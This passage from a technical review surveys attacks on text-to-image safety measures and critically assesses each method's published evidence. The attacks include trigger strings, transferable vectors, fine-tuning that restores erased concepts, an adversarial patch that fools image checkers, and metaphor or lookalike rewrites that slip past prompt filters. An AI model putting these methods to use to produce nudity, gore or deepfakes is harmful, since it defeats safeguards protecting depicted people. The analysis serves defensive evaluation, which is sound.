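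A user study tested this. Evaluators saw two pictures side by side, one from an ordinary caption and one from the same caption with a trigger, and chose the one that showed more of the target subject. The trigger scored 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so a trigger with no effect should score about 50 over 100 comparisons.

| Target subject | Three random tokens | Four-token trigger | Explicit request |
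|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 51 | 90 | 91.5 |
| Blood and violence | 50 | 68.5 | 75.5 |
| A public figure | 50 | 69 | 86 |
| Oil painting | 50 | 97 | 97 |

For nudity, the trigger was nearly as effective as an explicit request. For blood, it scored 68.5, which it could have reached by winning only 37 comparisons and tying the other 63. But the explicit request scored only 75.5, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not have produced much visible gore in these scenes.

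Zhai and colleagues also combined two triggers in one caption to add two subjects at once. They published examples but no success rate.

### Learned vectors that work on several erased models

Many erasure methods target only the vector of a concept's name, so other vectors may still produce pictures of that concept. *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) searched for such vectors using the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, without access to any erased version.

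The program first finds a vector that makes the model draw the concept. It then trains the model to stop responding to that vector, and searches again. Repeating these two steps pushes the search away from the concept's name and towards vectors that an erasure method is more likely to have missed. The attacker does this once for each concept and can then use the vector in a prompt as if it were a new word.

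Han and colleagues tested the vectors on four erased models, made with ESD, Concept Ablation, Forget-Me-Not and UCE (a closed-form editing method). The table gives the average share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. For comparison, it includes a vector that an attacker found by working directly on the Forget-Me-Not model.

| Erased concept | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | Vector found on one erased model | Transferable vector |
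|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 23.3% | 54.0% | 87.8% | 94.5% |
| English springer (a dog breed) | 17.8% | 4.3% | 27.8% | 42.8% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0% | 1.3% | 30.3% | 45.3% |
| Nudity | 17.2% | 36.2% | 31.5% | 64.9% |
| Barack Obama | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 55.5% |

Broad concepts were easier to recover than narrow ones. The method's advantage over Ring-A-Bell was largest for Obama, probably because no short sequence of tokens comes close enough to the vector for one person's face. Ordinary learned vectors can transfer badly. The one used for comparison restored Obama in 56% of pictures on the model where the attacker found it, but in none on the model where UCE had erased him.

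The averages cover a wide range of results. For nudity, the transferable vector succeeded 41.8% of the time against UCE and 87.3% against Forget-Me-Not, which produced nudity 56.0% of the time even without an attack. Results for other styles and people varied just as much. Monet's style came back in 9% to 29% of pictures, depending on the erasure method, and Brad Pitt's likeness in 81.5% to 97%.

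The search returns a series of candidate vectors, and the attacker still has to find out which one works. All four erased models also began as Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they shared a text encoder. A user can't type a vector into an ordinary prompt box, so the threat is to software that accepts learned vectors, which people use to teach a model a particular face or object. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) notes that most erasure methods were tested only on text prompts, and adds tests with learned vectors and with starting noise derived from images.

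Later work tries to get the same transfer with text. *ReLAPSe* (2026) trains a language model to write prompts that recover erased identities and styles, and reports that the recovery carries over to models erased by several methods. The training reward comes from an erased model's noise estimates, so the attacker needs access to the internals of at least one erased model.

### Restoring an erased concept by changing the weights

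Someone who has a copy of an erased model can also train it further. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a French horn, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to undo the erasure with two short rounds of fine-tuning. One reversed the direction of ESD's training. The other used DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few example pictures. A classifier measured how often the object appeared.

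| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In a timing test on one object, each restoration took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased objects were dormant in the model, but the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that an attacker can get them back with little effort. DreamBooth trains on pictures of the object, so it could reteach the model something it had lost. Testing how fast a model that had never seen a French horn learns to draw one would have been a useful control. The reversed ESD training avoids example pictures, but it needs noise estimates for the concept to train towards. The paper's text refers to signals inside the erased model, but its notation suggests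 that these estimates come from the original model, in which case the training copies the concept back from a model that never lost it.

DreamBooth did not always help, either. UCE had barely erased golf balls, which still appeared 68.5% of the time, and DreamBooth reduced that to 15.0%.

Better evidence for dormancy comes from a study, cited in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), in which an erased concept reappeared after fine-tuning on unrelated data. That training could not have taught the concept, so some ability to draw it must have survived the erasure. A concept can therefore return without an attacker, when a customer fine-tunes an erased model for an ordinary task.

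A change to the model's weights can also be a universal component. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, studied versions of Flux, a newer family of image models, with concepts erased. They found that erasure on Flux works by lowering attention to the concept's words, which determines how strongly those words influence each part of the picture. Their attack, ReFlux, raises that attention again with a 3.57-megabyte add-on. The attacker trains one add-on per concept and then writes prompts as usual. Each picture takes the normal half a minute, whereas attacks that search for a new prompt took more than 20 minutes on Flux.

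On 109 nudity prompts, ReFlux succeeded between 72.5% and 99.1% of the time across seven erased versions of Flux. Without the attack, the same versions produced nudity between 10.1% and 44.0% of the time. The attack also raised the rate from 44.0% to 100% on the original Flux model, from which nothing had been erased. Part of the increase on the erased models therefore comes from making nudity more prominent than it was before the erasure, so a success rate above 44.0% on those models doesn't measure how much of the concept the erasure left behind.

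These attacks require the model's weights. They matter most when a developer releases only the version of a model with concepts erased. An attacker has little reason to restore erased concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the original model is public.

### U3-Attack's image patch

U3-Attack's image patch is designed to get the finished picture past the image checker, whereas the attacks above are designed to make a model draw something. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker represents the whole picture as a single vector and compares it with several stored concepts, so a small patch of meaningless pattern can change the result.

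The invented checker for graphic injury described earlier has a stored vector of (2, 1, 2) and a threshold of 0.80. A hypothetical patch adds (0, 4, 0) to the vector of any picture that contains it.

| Picture | Score without patch | Vector with patch | Score with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open wound (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | (2, 6, 1) | 12 / (3 × 6.40) = 0.62 |
| Exact match for the concept (2, 1, 2) | 1.00 | (2, 5, 2) | 13 / (3 × 5.74) = 0.75 |

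The checker would now let both pictures through, although the injuries are still in plain view. Real embeddings don't add up this neatly, and a patch's effect varies from picture to picture, so it takes testing to find out whether one patch works on many pictures.

Yan and colleagues tested the patch on inpainting, in which a user uploads a picture and asks the model to repaint part of it. Both the upload and the result that the checker examines contain the patch. They used 61 test pictures, all with prompts for nudity, and generated four outputs for each. An output counted as a success if it passed the checker and a detector judged the picture unsafe after the patch was removed.

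They prepared the patch against Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, then tried it unchanged on two others, MHSC and Q16. For comparison, they also made a separate patch for each of the 61 pictures. The table gives the share of pictures that reached each number of successful outputs.

| Checker | Patch | At least 1 of 4 | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in checker | Shared | 98.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
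| Built-in checker | Single-image | 88.5% | 85.2% | 77.0% | 65.6% |
| MHSC | Shared | 54.1% | 37.7% | 24.6% | 14.8% |
| MHSC | Single-image | 34.4% | 23.0% | 16.4% | 14.8% |
| Q16 | Shared | 36.1% | 19.7% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Q16 | Single-image | 18.0% | 9.8% | 6.6% | 4.9% |

Against the built-in checker, the shared patch worked at least once on 60 of the 61 pictures and every time on 58. Against Q16, it worked at least once on 22 (36.1%) and every time on three. These rates are imprecise because there were so few pictures. The 36.1% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, even if the 61 pictures were a random sample of what attackers would upload.

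Surprisingly, the shared patch beat patches made for individual pictures. On the built-in checker, Yan and colleagues report average rates of 95.9% for the shared patch and 78.1% for the single-image patches over the four success rules. (The four single-image rates average 79.1%, so the published figure is probably a misprint.) They attribute the difference to overfitting. A patch made for one picture can depend on details of that picture, which change slightly each time the model generates an output. A patch made from hundreds of pictures has to work despite such differences.

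The results on the built-in checker fit this explanation. The shared patch beat the single-image patches by about 10 percentage points when one success in four outputs was enough, and by almost 30 when all four had to pass. The single-image patches often got one output past the checker, but did not reliably get all four past it.

On the other two checkers, by contrast, the shared patch led when one success was enough, but the two kinds of patch were exactly tied when all four outputs had to pass. If the shared patch were more robust to small changes, it should have kept its lead under the strictest rule. It seems to have succeeded at least once on more pictures, but not reliably on the additional ones. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of more varied pictures from the effect of more training, since a patch made from hundreds of pictures may have had both.

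### U3-Attack's substitutes and erased models

The text component of U3-Attack is a reusable set of substitute strings for each sensitive word. Each string has nearly the same embedding as the word it replaces. For a new prompt, the attacker only has to pick the string that keeps the whole sentence's embedding closest to the original.

Yan and colleagues tested this on 280 prompts for sexual content, generating two images per prompt with no filter or checker in place. The figures are averages over three detectors.

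| Model | At least one unsafe picture | Both pictures unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unprotected | 95.0% | 79.5% |
| SLD, maximum | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| ESD | 30.8% | 6.5% |

The reusable sets did about as well on the same three models as the strings that MMA-Diffusion makes for each input. Reuse didn't help against erasure.

As with MMA-Diffusion, the drop probably occurs because closely matching the word's vector helps little once the model no longer responds to that vector. Han and colleagues therefore move their search away from the vector of the concept's name. Their vectors recovered nudity from ESD 72.4% of the time, though with different prompts and a different detector.

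Even the 30.8% may overstate what the substitutes achieved. The comparison doesn't include the original, undisguised prompts, so the attack's effect can't be separated from nudity that ESD had failed to remove. In the Ring-A-Bell tests, one in eight nudity prompts succeeded against ESD without any attack.

### Across inputs, across concepts and across systems

"Universal" can mean that a component works on many inputs, for many concepts or on many systems. The published evidence is good for reuse across inputs, almost absent for reuse across concepts and mixed for reuse across systems.

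| Component | The attacker needs one for each | Work left for each input | Tried on other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell's vector | Concept | A new token search | Erased models, Flux, online services |
| Trigger string | Subject | Add the string | Midjourney |
| Transferable vector | Concept | Write a prompt around it | Four erased versions of one model |
| ReFlux add-on | Concept and model | Write a prompt | None |
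| U3-Attack's patch | Checker | Add the patch to the picture | Two other checkers, a commercial service |
| U3-Attack's substitutes | Sensitive word | Choose the best fit | Erased models, commercial services |

Triggers and the patch come closest to being universal across inputs, because they worked on captions and pictures that the researchers had not used to make them. However, the captions all described people and the patch tests all involved nudity, so it is an extrapolation to say that either works on any input. Ring-A-Bell is universal across inputs only until its search begins.

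No component in the table has been shown to work for several concepts. An attacker who wants both nudity and gore needs two vectors, two triggers or two sets of substitutes. The patch might be an exception, because it lowers a picture's similarity to all the concepts the checker would otherwise flag, but Yan and colleagues didn't test it on violence.

How well an attack transfers between systems depends on how much they have in common. Hsu and colleagues describe Ring-A-Bell as "model-agnostic", meaning that an evaluator can prepare the whole test without knowing the target model. But *Erased but Exploitable* (2026), a study of attacks on erased models, lists it as requiring the target's text encoder. Tests on Flux, which uses a text encoder called T5, support the second description. On the unerased model, Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts succeeded 40.4% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the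 original prompts.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause by building the nudity vector with each encoder and listing the vocabulary words closest to it. The closest words all concerned nudity with CLIP, but included "matter" and "leader" with T5. T5's embeddings depend heavily on the whole sentence, so an average difference between sentences doesn't point to any particular word. Ring-A-Bell still raised the rate for violence on the same model from 65.5% to 75.7%, so Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that it fails on Flux fits the nudity results better than the violence results.

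The nudity trigger failed on Midjourney version 5, and an ethnicity trigger seldom worked on version 6, although other triggers did work. Zhai and colleagues' search also found working triggers for a model with the BERT text encoder, but an attacker has to rerun the search for the new encoder and gets different strings. The patch's success rate fell by almost half on one unfamiliar checker and by almost two-thirds on the other. Combined with the substitutes, the patch succeeded on about a third of the pictures on a commercial inpainting service.

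*Concept Score Relearning* (2026) claims to cover the broadest range of systems. It applies one training objective to erased versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and reports average success rates of 40.3% and 50.5% on a strict test for nudity. The two models generate images in substantially different ways, so this is good evidence that erasure can be reversed on more than one design. But the attacker has to retrain each model separately, and nothing made for one carries over to the other.

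## Semantic attacks: harmful pictures from harmless wording

Semantic attacks exploit a weakness shared by nearly every service with a prompt filter. The filter checks what the words mean, but the harm lies in what the picture shows, and two prompts with very different meanings can produce almost the same picture. By contrast, a trigger string or an image patch exploits a quirk of one encoder or checker, so it often stops working on another system.

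OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) already described this weakness. Testers of an early version found what the card calls "visual synonyms", harmless words that produce content OpenAI wants to moderate. The company concluded that input checks needed to be combined with other safeguards.

Suspicious wording can also produce harmless pictures. When OpenAI first trained a classifier to recognise sexually suggestive pictures, it labelled each training picture by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt. Flagged prompts sometimes produced safe pictures, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. Relabelling the pictures with an image-analysis tool raised the classifier's score on one test set from 73.9 to 81.1, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

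### Descriptions that look alike when drawn

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, turned visual synonyms into an automatic attack. They look for a harmless phrase b to replace a sensitive phrase a, under two conditions:

similarity in appearance (a, b) ≈ 1

similarity in meaning (a, b) ≪ 1

Suppose a service refused all pictures of the Moon. A prompt for a round, pale cheese glowing in the night sky contains no banned word and means something quite different from "the Moon", but the picture could be hard to tell from one of the Moon.

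The service could add "cheese" to its blocklist, but then it would refuse everyone who asks for a picture of cheese. Blocking a gibberish string avoids this problem because ordinary users never type it. Each object also has many lookalikes, so the service would have to block many ordinary phrases. Comparing embeddings of single words doesn't help either, because the vector for "cheese" is far from the vector for "Moon".

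A filter that reads the whole prompt has a better chance of catching the attack, because the substituted words may not fit their context, as with cheese that glows in the sky. The attack replaces only the phrases that seem likely to cause a refusal, so the rest of the sentence may still show what the user wants.

Huang and colleagues use a large language model to find the sensitive phrases and suggest replacements. At first the model suggested words with similar spelling instead of things that look similar, and the resulting picture was harmless. Rewriting a prompt takes about 5.5 seconds and requires no queries to the image service, so the attacker needs only a language model.

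The attack was tested on six image models, five of them commercial. On 100 prompts, an average of 91.5% of the rewritten versions passed the safety check, which was the only criterion for success. No person or classifier judged whether the pictures were harmful.

The average also includes Stable Diffusion XL, where every attack in the comparison scored 100%, even those that produce gibberish. That result reflects the filter, or the lack of one, rather than the attacks. On DALL·E 3, the perception-guided attack scored 72%.

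The paper does measure whether each picture matches the original request, and every attack scores about the same. But the score covers the whole scene, so a match is weak evidence that the picture still shows the harmful part.

Zhang and colleagues used the perception-guided attack as a baseline when they tested their metaphor attack. Of 40 prompts sent to DALL·E 3, 55% passed and 43% produced a picture that an automatic classifier judged unsafe. Only 8% of the rewritten prompts passed a text classifier placed in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4, probably because the classifier reacted to words that the attack had left unchanged.

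### Metaphor-based attacks

Zhang and colleagues change the whole description. Their method is modelled on the party game Taboo, in which one player describes an object without naming it and the other guesses what it is. In their harmless example, an aeroplane becomes "a flying steel giant that carries many people". "Steel giant" is the metaphor, while "flying" and "carries many people" are the context, which rules out a ship or a robot. In the attack, a language model writes the description and the image model infers what it refers to.

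One copy of a language model generates metaphors, a second generates contexts to go with them, and a third combines each pair into a prompt. This gives the attacker dozens of candidates. The program sends a few to the service and records the results, then trains a small statistical model to predict which of the remaining candidates is most likely to work. It stops when a returned picture is similar enough to the original request.

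Metaphors contribute less to the attack's success than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured how often the prompts still produced an unsafe picture with both a text classifier and an image filter in place. Prompts written without metaphors or contexts succeeded 62% of the time. Adding only metaphors raised this to 67%, adding only contexts to 71%, and adding both to 79%.

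The main tests used 100 prompts from the I2P set in each of four categories (sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content). The prompts were chosen by hand because a random sample of I2P contained many vague or harmless ones. Six other attacks served as comparisons. Of the four image models, only Stable Diffusion 1.4 was tested with all fourteen defences, and the other three appear only in smaller tests.

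The table gives the share of prompts that produced a picture an automatic classifier judged unsafe, averaged over the four categories. An internal defence never refuses, so it has no pass rate.

| Defence | Metaphor prompts that passed | Unsafe picture, metaphor attack | Unsafe picture, best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 84% | 74% | 38% (SneakyPrompt) |
| Text classifier | 94% | 80% | 53% (SneakyPrompt) |
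| Image classifier | 100% | 89% | 86% (SneakyPrompt) |
| CLIP-based image filter | 100% | 88% | 83% (SneakyPrompt) |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in checker | 100% | 81% | 76% (SneakyPrompt) |
| Text classifier and CLIP-based filter | 94% | 79% | 49% (SneakyPrompt) |
| Latent Guard | 100% | 91% | 83% (perception-guided) |
| GuardT2I | 91% | 82% | 65% (perception-guided) |
| SLD, strong | – | 69% | 70% (Ring-A-Bell) |
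| SLD, maximum | – | 58% | 61% (Ring-A-Bell) |
| MACE | – | 81% | 76% (MMA-Diffusion) |
| SAFREE | – | 79% | 85% (Ring-A-Bell) |
| SafeGen, strong | – | 66% | 68% (Ring-A-Bell) |
| SafeGen, maximum | – | 54% | 60% (MMA-Diffusion) |

The metaphor attack did best against all eight external defences but only one of the six internal ones. Its advantage was clearest against defences that check the prompt. The text classifier flagged 96% of the original prompts but let through 94% of the metaphorical ones. Latent Guard and GuardT2I, which their developers trained on adversarial prompts, did little or no better. The plain word list stopped more metaphorical prompts than any of these three.

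The perfect pass rates against image filters are less impressive. On a separate set of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP-based filter detected 78% of the sexual pictures but only 4% of the violent, 2% of the disturbing and 12% of the illegal ones. Almost any attack in the last three categories would therefore have got past it.

The internal defences reduced success more, though the paper doesn't report how often the original prompts succeeded against them. Every attack in the comparison had a success rate of at least 64% against MACE, a concept-erasure method, so MACE probably failed to remove much of this content in the first place.

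The comparison with other attacks is also uneven. The metaphor attack learns from the service's responses and can try again. Of the six baselines, only SneakyPrompt does the same. The rest send a finished prompt without feedback. Part of the gap between the metaphor and perception-guided attacks therefore comes from the extra attempts.

The comparison with SneakyPrompt is fairer. Against the combined text and image filters, the metaphor attack took 8 queries on average, compared with SneakyPrompt's 24. Against GuardT2I it took 6, compared with 20. Trying the candidates in turn, without the predictive model, took 19 queries against the combined filters and succeeded slightly more often, which suggests that the attack succeeds because of its wording and that the predictive model only saves queries.

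The metaphorical prompts are also fluent. Zhang and colleagues measured their average perplexity at about 48, compared with 74 for the original requests and more than 10,000 for the strings from MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell. A perplexity filter strict enough to block the metaphorical prompts would also block many prompts from ordinary users.

### Transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues took prompts made to attack Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the combined filters and sent them unchanged to two newer models behind the same filters. The table shows the share of these prompts that produced an unsafe picture.

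| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68% | 47% | 51% |
| Violent | 91% | 90% | 93% |
| Disturbing | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| Illegal | 69% | 58% | 52% |

The violent prompts were just as successful after transfer, while the success rates of the sexual prompts fell by between a quarter and a third. The paper states that all the rates stayed above 50%, but it also reports one of 47%. Still, these prompts transferred much better than most universal components do.

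The share of sexual prompts that got past the filters fell from 99% to about 80% on both newer models. The text classifier received the same prompts each time, so the additional refusals must have come from the image filter, perhaps because the newer models rendered the content more clearly.

On DALL·E 3, 38 of 40 metaphorical prompts passed. A classifier labelled 25 of the pictures unsafe, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, labelled 31 unsafe. The attack needed seven queries on average. With so few prompts, the rate of 25 in 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

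OpenAI has since replaced DALL·E 3, but newer work suggests the weakness persists. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports that people can get restricted pictures from several current systems by rewording a request, without optimisation or access to the model.

### Whether a language model can spot the prompts

Current services probably use a language model to screen prompts, so the results against older text classifiers may not apply to them. Zhang and colleagues claim that even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fail to detect metaphorical prompts accurately, but they give much less evidence for this than for the rest of the paper.

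They collected 100 sexual prompts, 100 metaphorical prompts from their attack and 100 safe prompts. They asked each of four language models to estimate, five times per prompt, the probability that the prompt contained sexual content. As described, the task covered only the text, not what an image model would draw from it. The table gives the average estimate ± the standard deviation across prompts.

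| Language model | Sexual prompts | Safe prompts | Metaphorical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 ± 0.31 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83 ± 0.27 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.26 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.85 ± 0.33 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.84 ± 0.34 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.41 ± 0.34 |

The models' confidence was clearly lower for the metaphors than for the openly sexual prompts. But a filter has to accept or refuse each prompt, and the paper sets no cut-off for that decision. It therefore reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, so it can't show that detection fails.

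The published averages do allow a rough estimate. For any set of numbers with standard deviation s, the share that lies at least d above the average can't exceed

s² / (s² + d²)

and the same limit holds for the share at least d below it. Suppose GPT-5 refused every prompt that it rated above 0.10. For the safe prompts, s is 0.02 and d is 0.08, so it would wrongly refuse at most about 6%. For the metaphors, s is 0.27 and d is 0.25, so it would miss at most 54% and catch at least 46%. With Claude Opus 4.5 and a cut-off of 0.20, the same calculation gives at most 7% false alarms and at least 52% caught.

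These are worst cases, so the models may have separated the two groups much better. But the cut-offs were chosen after the results were known, and the safe prompts were unusually easy to classify because Zhang and colleagues made them by having Claude Opus 4.5 remove the explicit descriptions from sexual prompts. A real service also receives requests for life drawings, medical illustrations and romantic scenes, which might get the same middling scores as the metaphors. With a low cut-off, the service could refuse many of these requests.

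The paper supports its claim with a statistical test showing that the estimates for metaphors fall between 0.2 and 0.7, but this kind of test concerns the average and doesn't show where individual prompts fall. The discussion also gives Claude's uncertainty as 0.78, while the paper's table gives 0.54 for the same measure.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar check that did produce a decision. They asked GPT-4o whether each of 1,000 prompts contained harmful content. It missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the versions rewritten by the perception-guided attack. They tested no harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rate is again unknown. A "miss" may also have been correct if the rewritten prompt would have produced a harmless picture.

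### Splitting a scene, and writing inside a picture

Some attacks divide a forbidden scene into parts that are each harmless when described alone, so the harm appears only when the model draws them together. Deng and Chen's DACA uses a language model to do this. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it passed DALL·E 3's checks 84% of the time, more often than the perception-guided attack, but its success rate was only 30% on DALL·E 2 and 2% on Hunyuan, a Chinese model. Its descriptions sometimes exceeded 1,000 tokens, and both services limit prompt length, so the low scores reflect those limits more than successful safety checks.

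Other attacks put the harm in text inside the picture, such as fraudulent text on a document in an otherwise ordinary scene. These attacks became practical only when image models learned to draw legible paragraphs. According to *TYPO* (2026), how often commercial models fulfilled requests for harmful text differed by 43.8% depending on whether the request was for writing in a picture or for ordinary text.

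*Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on seven recent models, including two of OpenAI's and two of Google's. The attack succeeded 65.57% of the time on average. Undisguised requests succeeded about 26.5% of the time, so the attack added roughly 39 percentage points. It succeeded least often against OpenAI's models (42% to 58%) and most often against Hunyuan's newer model (82% and 91% on the two sets of requests).

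Most image checkers look for nudity or gore, which a photograph of a whiteboard doesn't contain. In the same tests, the attack still had a high success rate against several of these checkers.

Ying and colleagues also tested a defence that Zhang and colleagues left out, a language model instructed to work out the intent behind a prompt. It caught 64 of 100 attack prompts and wrongly blocked 4 of 200 harmless ones. The attacks concerned text within images, and the harmless prompts were photo captions and exam questions, which are easy to recognise as harmless. Even so, the result suggests that this defence can catch most disguised prompts with few false alarms.

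### When a resemblance is harmful

The perception-guided attack replaces one thing with another that looks like it, so one could object that the resulting picture is harmless. If an attacker asks for a kitchen ingredient that resembles an illegal drug, the service returns a picture of a kitchen ingredient. That picture harms nobody, and it is hard to see what the filter should have done differently.

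Whether the objection holds depends on how the picture would do harm. If the harm comes from its appearance, a picture that looks like the forbidden one is just as harmful. A viewer reacts to the sight of a realistic wound whether the prompt mentioned a wound or stage make-up, and the same is true of nudity. A deepfake harms its subject because it looks real but isn't. OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.0 could make fake pictures of real people and events more convincing.

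The objection is much stronger for pictures of wrongdoing. Viewers will see people carrying boxes out of a warehouse as thieves only if they have some reason to. A picture of someone secretly filming a neighbour doesn't invade anyone's privacy if neither person exists. In such cases, even the original request would have produced a fairly harmless picture, and the disguised version may have lost the one detail that made the original objectionable.

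Three of the five categories used by Huang and colleagues (discrimination, illegal acts and privacy) consist largely of such scenes, and the attack did best on these three. The table covers the three services on which results differed noticeably between categories, with 200 prompts per category.

| Service | All five categories | Pornographic and violent | Discrimination, illegal and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
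| DALL·E 2 | 90.5% | 77.5% | 99.2% |
| DALL·E 3 | 83.6% | 69.3% | 93.2% |
| CogView3 | 95.3% | 90.8% | 98.3% |

The rate on DALL·E 3 falls from 83.6% to 69.3% when counting only the categories where the harm is clearly in how the picture looks, and to 60.5% for pornographic prompts alone. All three figures count prompts that passed, whether or not the resulting picture was harmful, so the true success rate is lower still.

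Leaving out the doubtful categories has less effect on the metaphor attack. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the combined filters, its average rises only from 78% over all four categories to 79.5% over the sexual and violent ones. Some cases are still debatable. One "disturbing" request, for example, is for a demon deceiving a person, which many services would accept as fantasy art.

Zhang and colleagues also use a vision-language model to judge which pictures are unsafe, and it might wrongly flag harmless pictures that look a little like forbidden ones. They checked it only on pictures generated from sensitive prompts, where it flagged about nine in ten, so they didn't measure how often it makes this mistake.

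Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, use a stricter rule. A rewritten prompt succeeds only if a detector finds the picture harmful and the picture is also similar to the one that the original prompt produced:

success = [harm score ≥ threshold] × [picture similarity ≥ threshold]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The comparison picture comes from the same protected model, so it normally shows the requested scene without the harmful content. To meet both conditions, a picture must show the requested scene with the harmful content included.

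They also removed every prompt that already produced harmful pictures on any of their six protected models, which left 466 of 854 nudity prompts and 216 of 723 violence prompts. The original prompts therefore have a success rate of zero on these models, so content that a defence had failed to remove can't inflate the result. More than 30% of the rewritten prompts also worked on commercial systems such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. The method keeps successful rewrites as examples for later ones, so it is partly universal as well as semantic.

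Harmful writing raises the opposite problem. A picture can look like a page of dangerous instructions but be useless because the instructions are wrong. Ying and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the writing amounted to a harmful answer, and it agreed with human volunteers 92.5% of the time. But volunteers usually can't tell whether a technical procedure would work. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine infographics from Images 2.0, who found that "in limited cases" they were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. Without that kind of review, a success rate for technical instructions shows that the filter failed, but not how dangerous the resulting pictures were.

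### Why the wording works

Zhang and colleagues attribute their attack's success mainly to ambiguity. A metaphor could mean several things, so the filter detects no clear sign of harm. As evidence, they cite the middling estimates from the four language models and a map of how two text classifiers represent the prompts, in which the metaphors form a group separate from both the safe and the sexual prompts.

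The map is consistent with the claim that these classifiers were not trained on such prompts. If the metaphors really form a separate group, as the map suggests, a developer could train a classifier to recognise them. This would need testing, because t-SNE, the technique behind the map, reduces vectors with hundreds of entries to two dimensions and can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

Ambiguity explains why a prompt passes the filter, but not why the picture is harmful, since an ambiguous prompt could just as well produce something innocent. *SurrogatePrompt* (Ba, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the harmful picture. A filter learns from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. An image model learns from a vast collection of captioned pictures, without such labels, and picks up associations that the filter doesn't have. For example, it may connect a description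 with a particular politician even if the prompt never gives the name.

Ba and colleagues used this idea against Midjourney in 2023. Their prompts for violent scenes with political figures passed its filter 88% of the time, and prompts for gory ones 54.3%. These rates alone don't show why the prompts passed.

Cases with no attacker are better evidence for learned associations. OpenAI found that the early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures nobody had named or produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, including one about a picnic. Those prompts had no hidden meaning for a filter to miss, and the model added the content because of what it had learned. By launch, OpenAI had reduced such pictures to 0.7% on a set of prompts meant to provoke them.

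The transfer results support the same conclusion. The violent prompts worked equally well on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, which are built differently, so a shared quirk is an unlikely cause. Both models may have learned similar associations from similar pictures, or they may simply follow descriptions well and draw whatever the words describe. The second explanation is enough for the perception-guided attack, in which the model draws the cheese it was asked for and the viewer sees the Moon.

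The text encoder may add a further mismatch between the filter and the image generator. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), filters based on language models take account of negation and sentence structure, but CLIP treats a prompt more like a loose collection of words. An image model that uses CLIP may well draw an elephant when given the prompt "a room with no elephant", even though a language model would interpret the prompt correctly. This applies only to generators with a weak text encoder, so it should matter less as text encoders improve.

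The two main explanations call for different responses. A developer can reduce ambiguity with a better filter, and results from Ying and colleagues suggest that this helps. Learned associations are harder to deal with, because the filter would have to predict what a particular image model will draw, and that can vary between runs. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same metaphorical prompt several times from different random noise, only some of the pictures contained nudity, so no decision based on the text alone could be right for all of them.

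## Working out what access an attack needs

Because results vary between runs, an attacker's chances depend partly on how often they can try, as well as on what they can inspect, upload and learn from a refusal. A paper lists these assumptions in its threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. A company can learn little from a high success rate if its service doesn't offer the access that the attack assumes.

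To apply a paper to a particular service, an evaluator can ask what the attacker wants, which components they can inspect, what they may upload, what information the service returns, how many queries they can make, and what skill and outside tools they need. This order is best because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. For example, someone who will accept any violent picture and has an unprotected model at home doesn't need an attack.

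### What the attacker wants and can inspect

Papers differ in which checks the attacker tries to get past. The perception-guided attack targets only the prompt filter. Huang and colleagues chose this target because, they argue, prompt filters are cheaper and more widely used, and image checkers are generally easier to get past. In OpenAI's own measurements for Images 2.0, however, the image check caught more violations than the prompt check. The attack may still work on a service with a strong image checker, but its threat model gives no reason to expect that.

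White-box access means access to a component's weights and gradients. An evaluator has to settle it separately for the text encoder, the prompt filter, the image generator and the image checker. The Ring-A-Bell paper shows how much can depend on this. Hsu and colleagues first derive an attack for someone who has the weights of a protected model and of the original. It looks for a text s that makes the protected model's noise estimates match those the original would make for the forbidden concept, added up over the steps of image generation:

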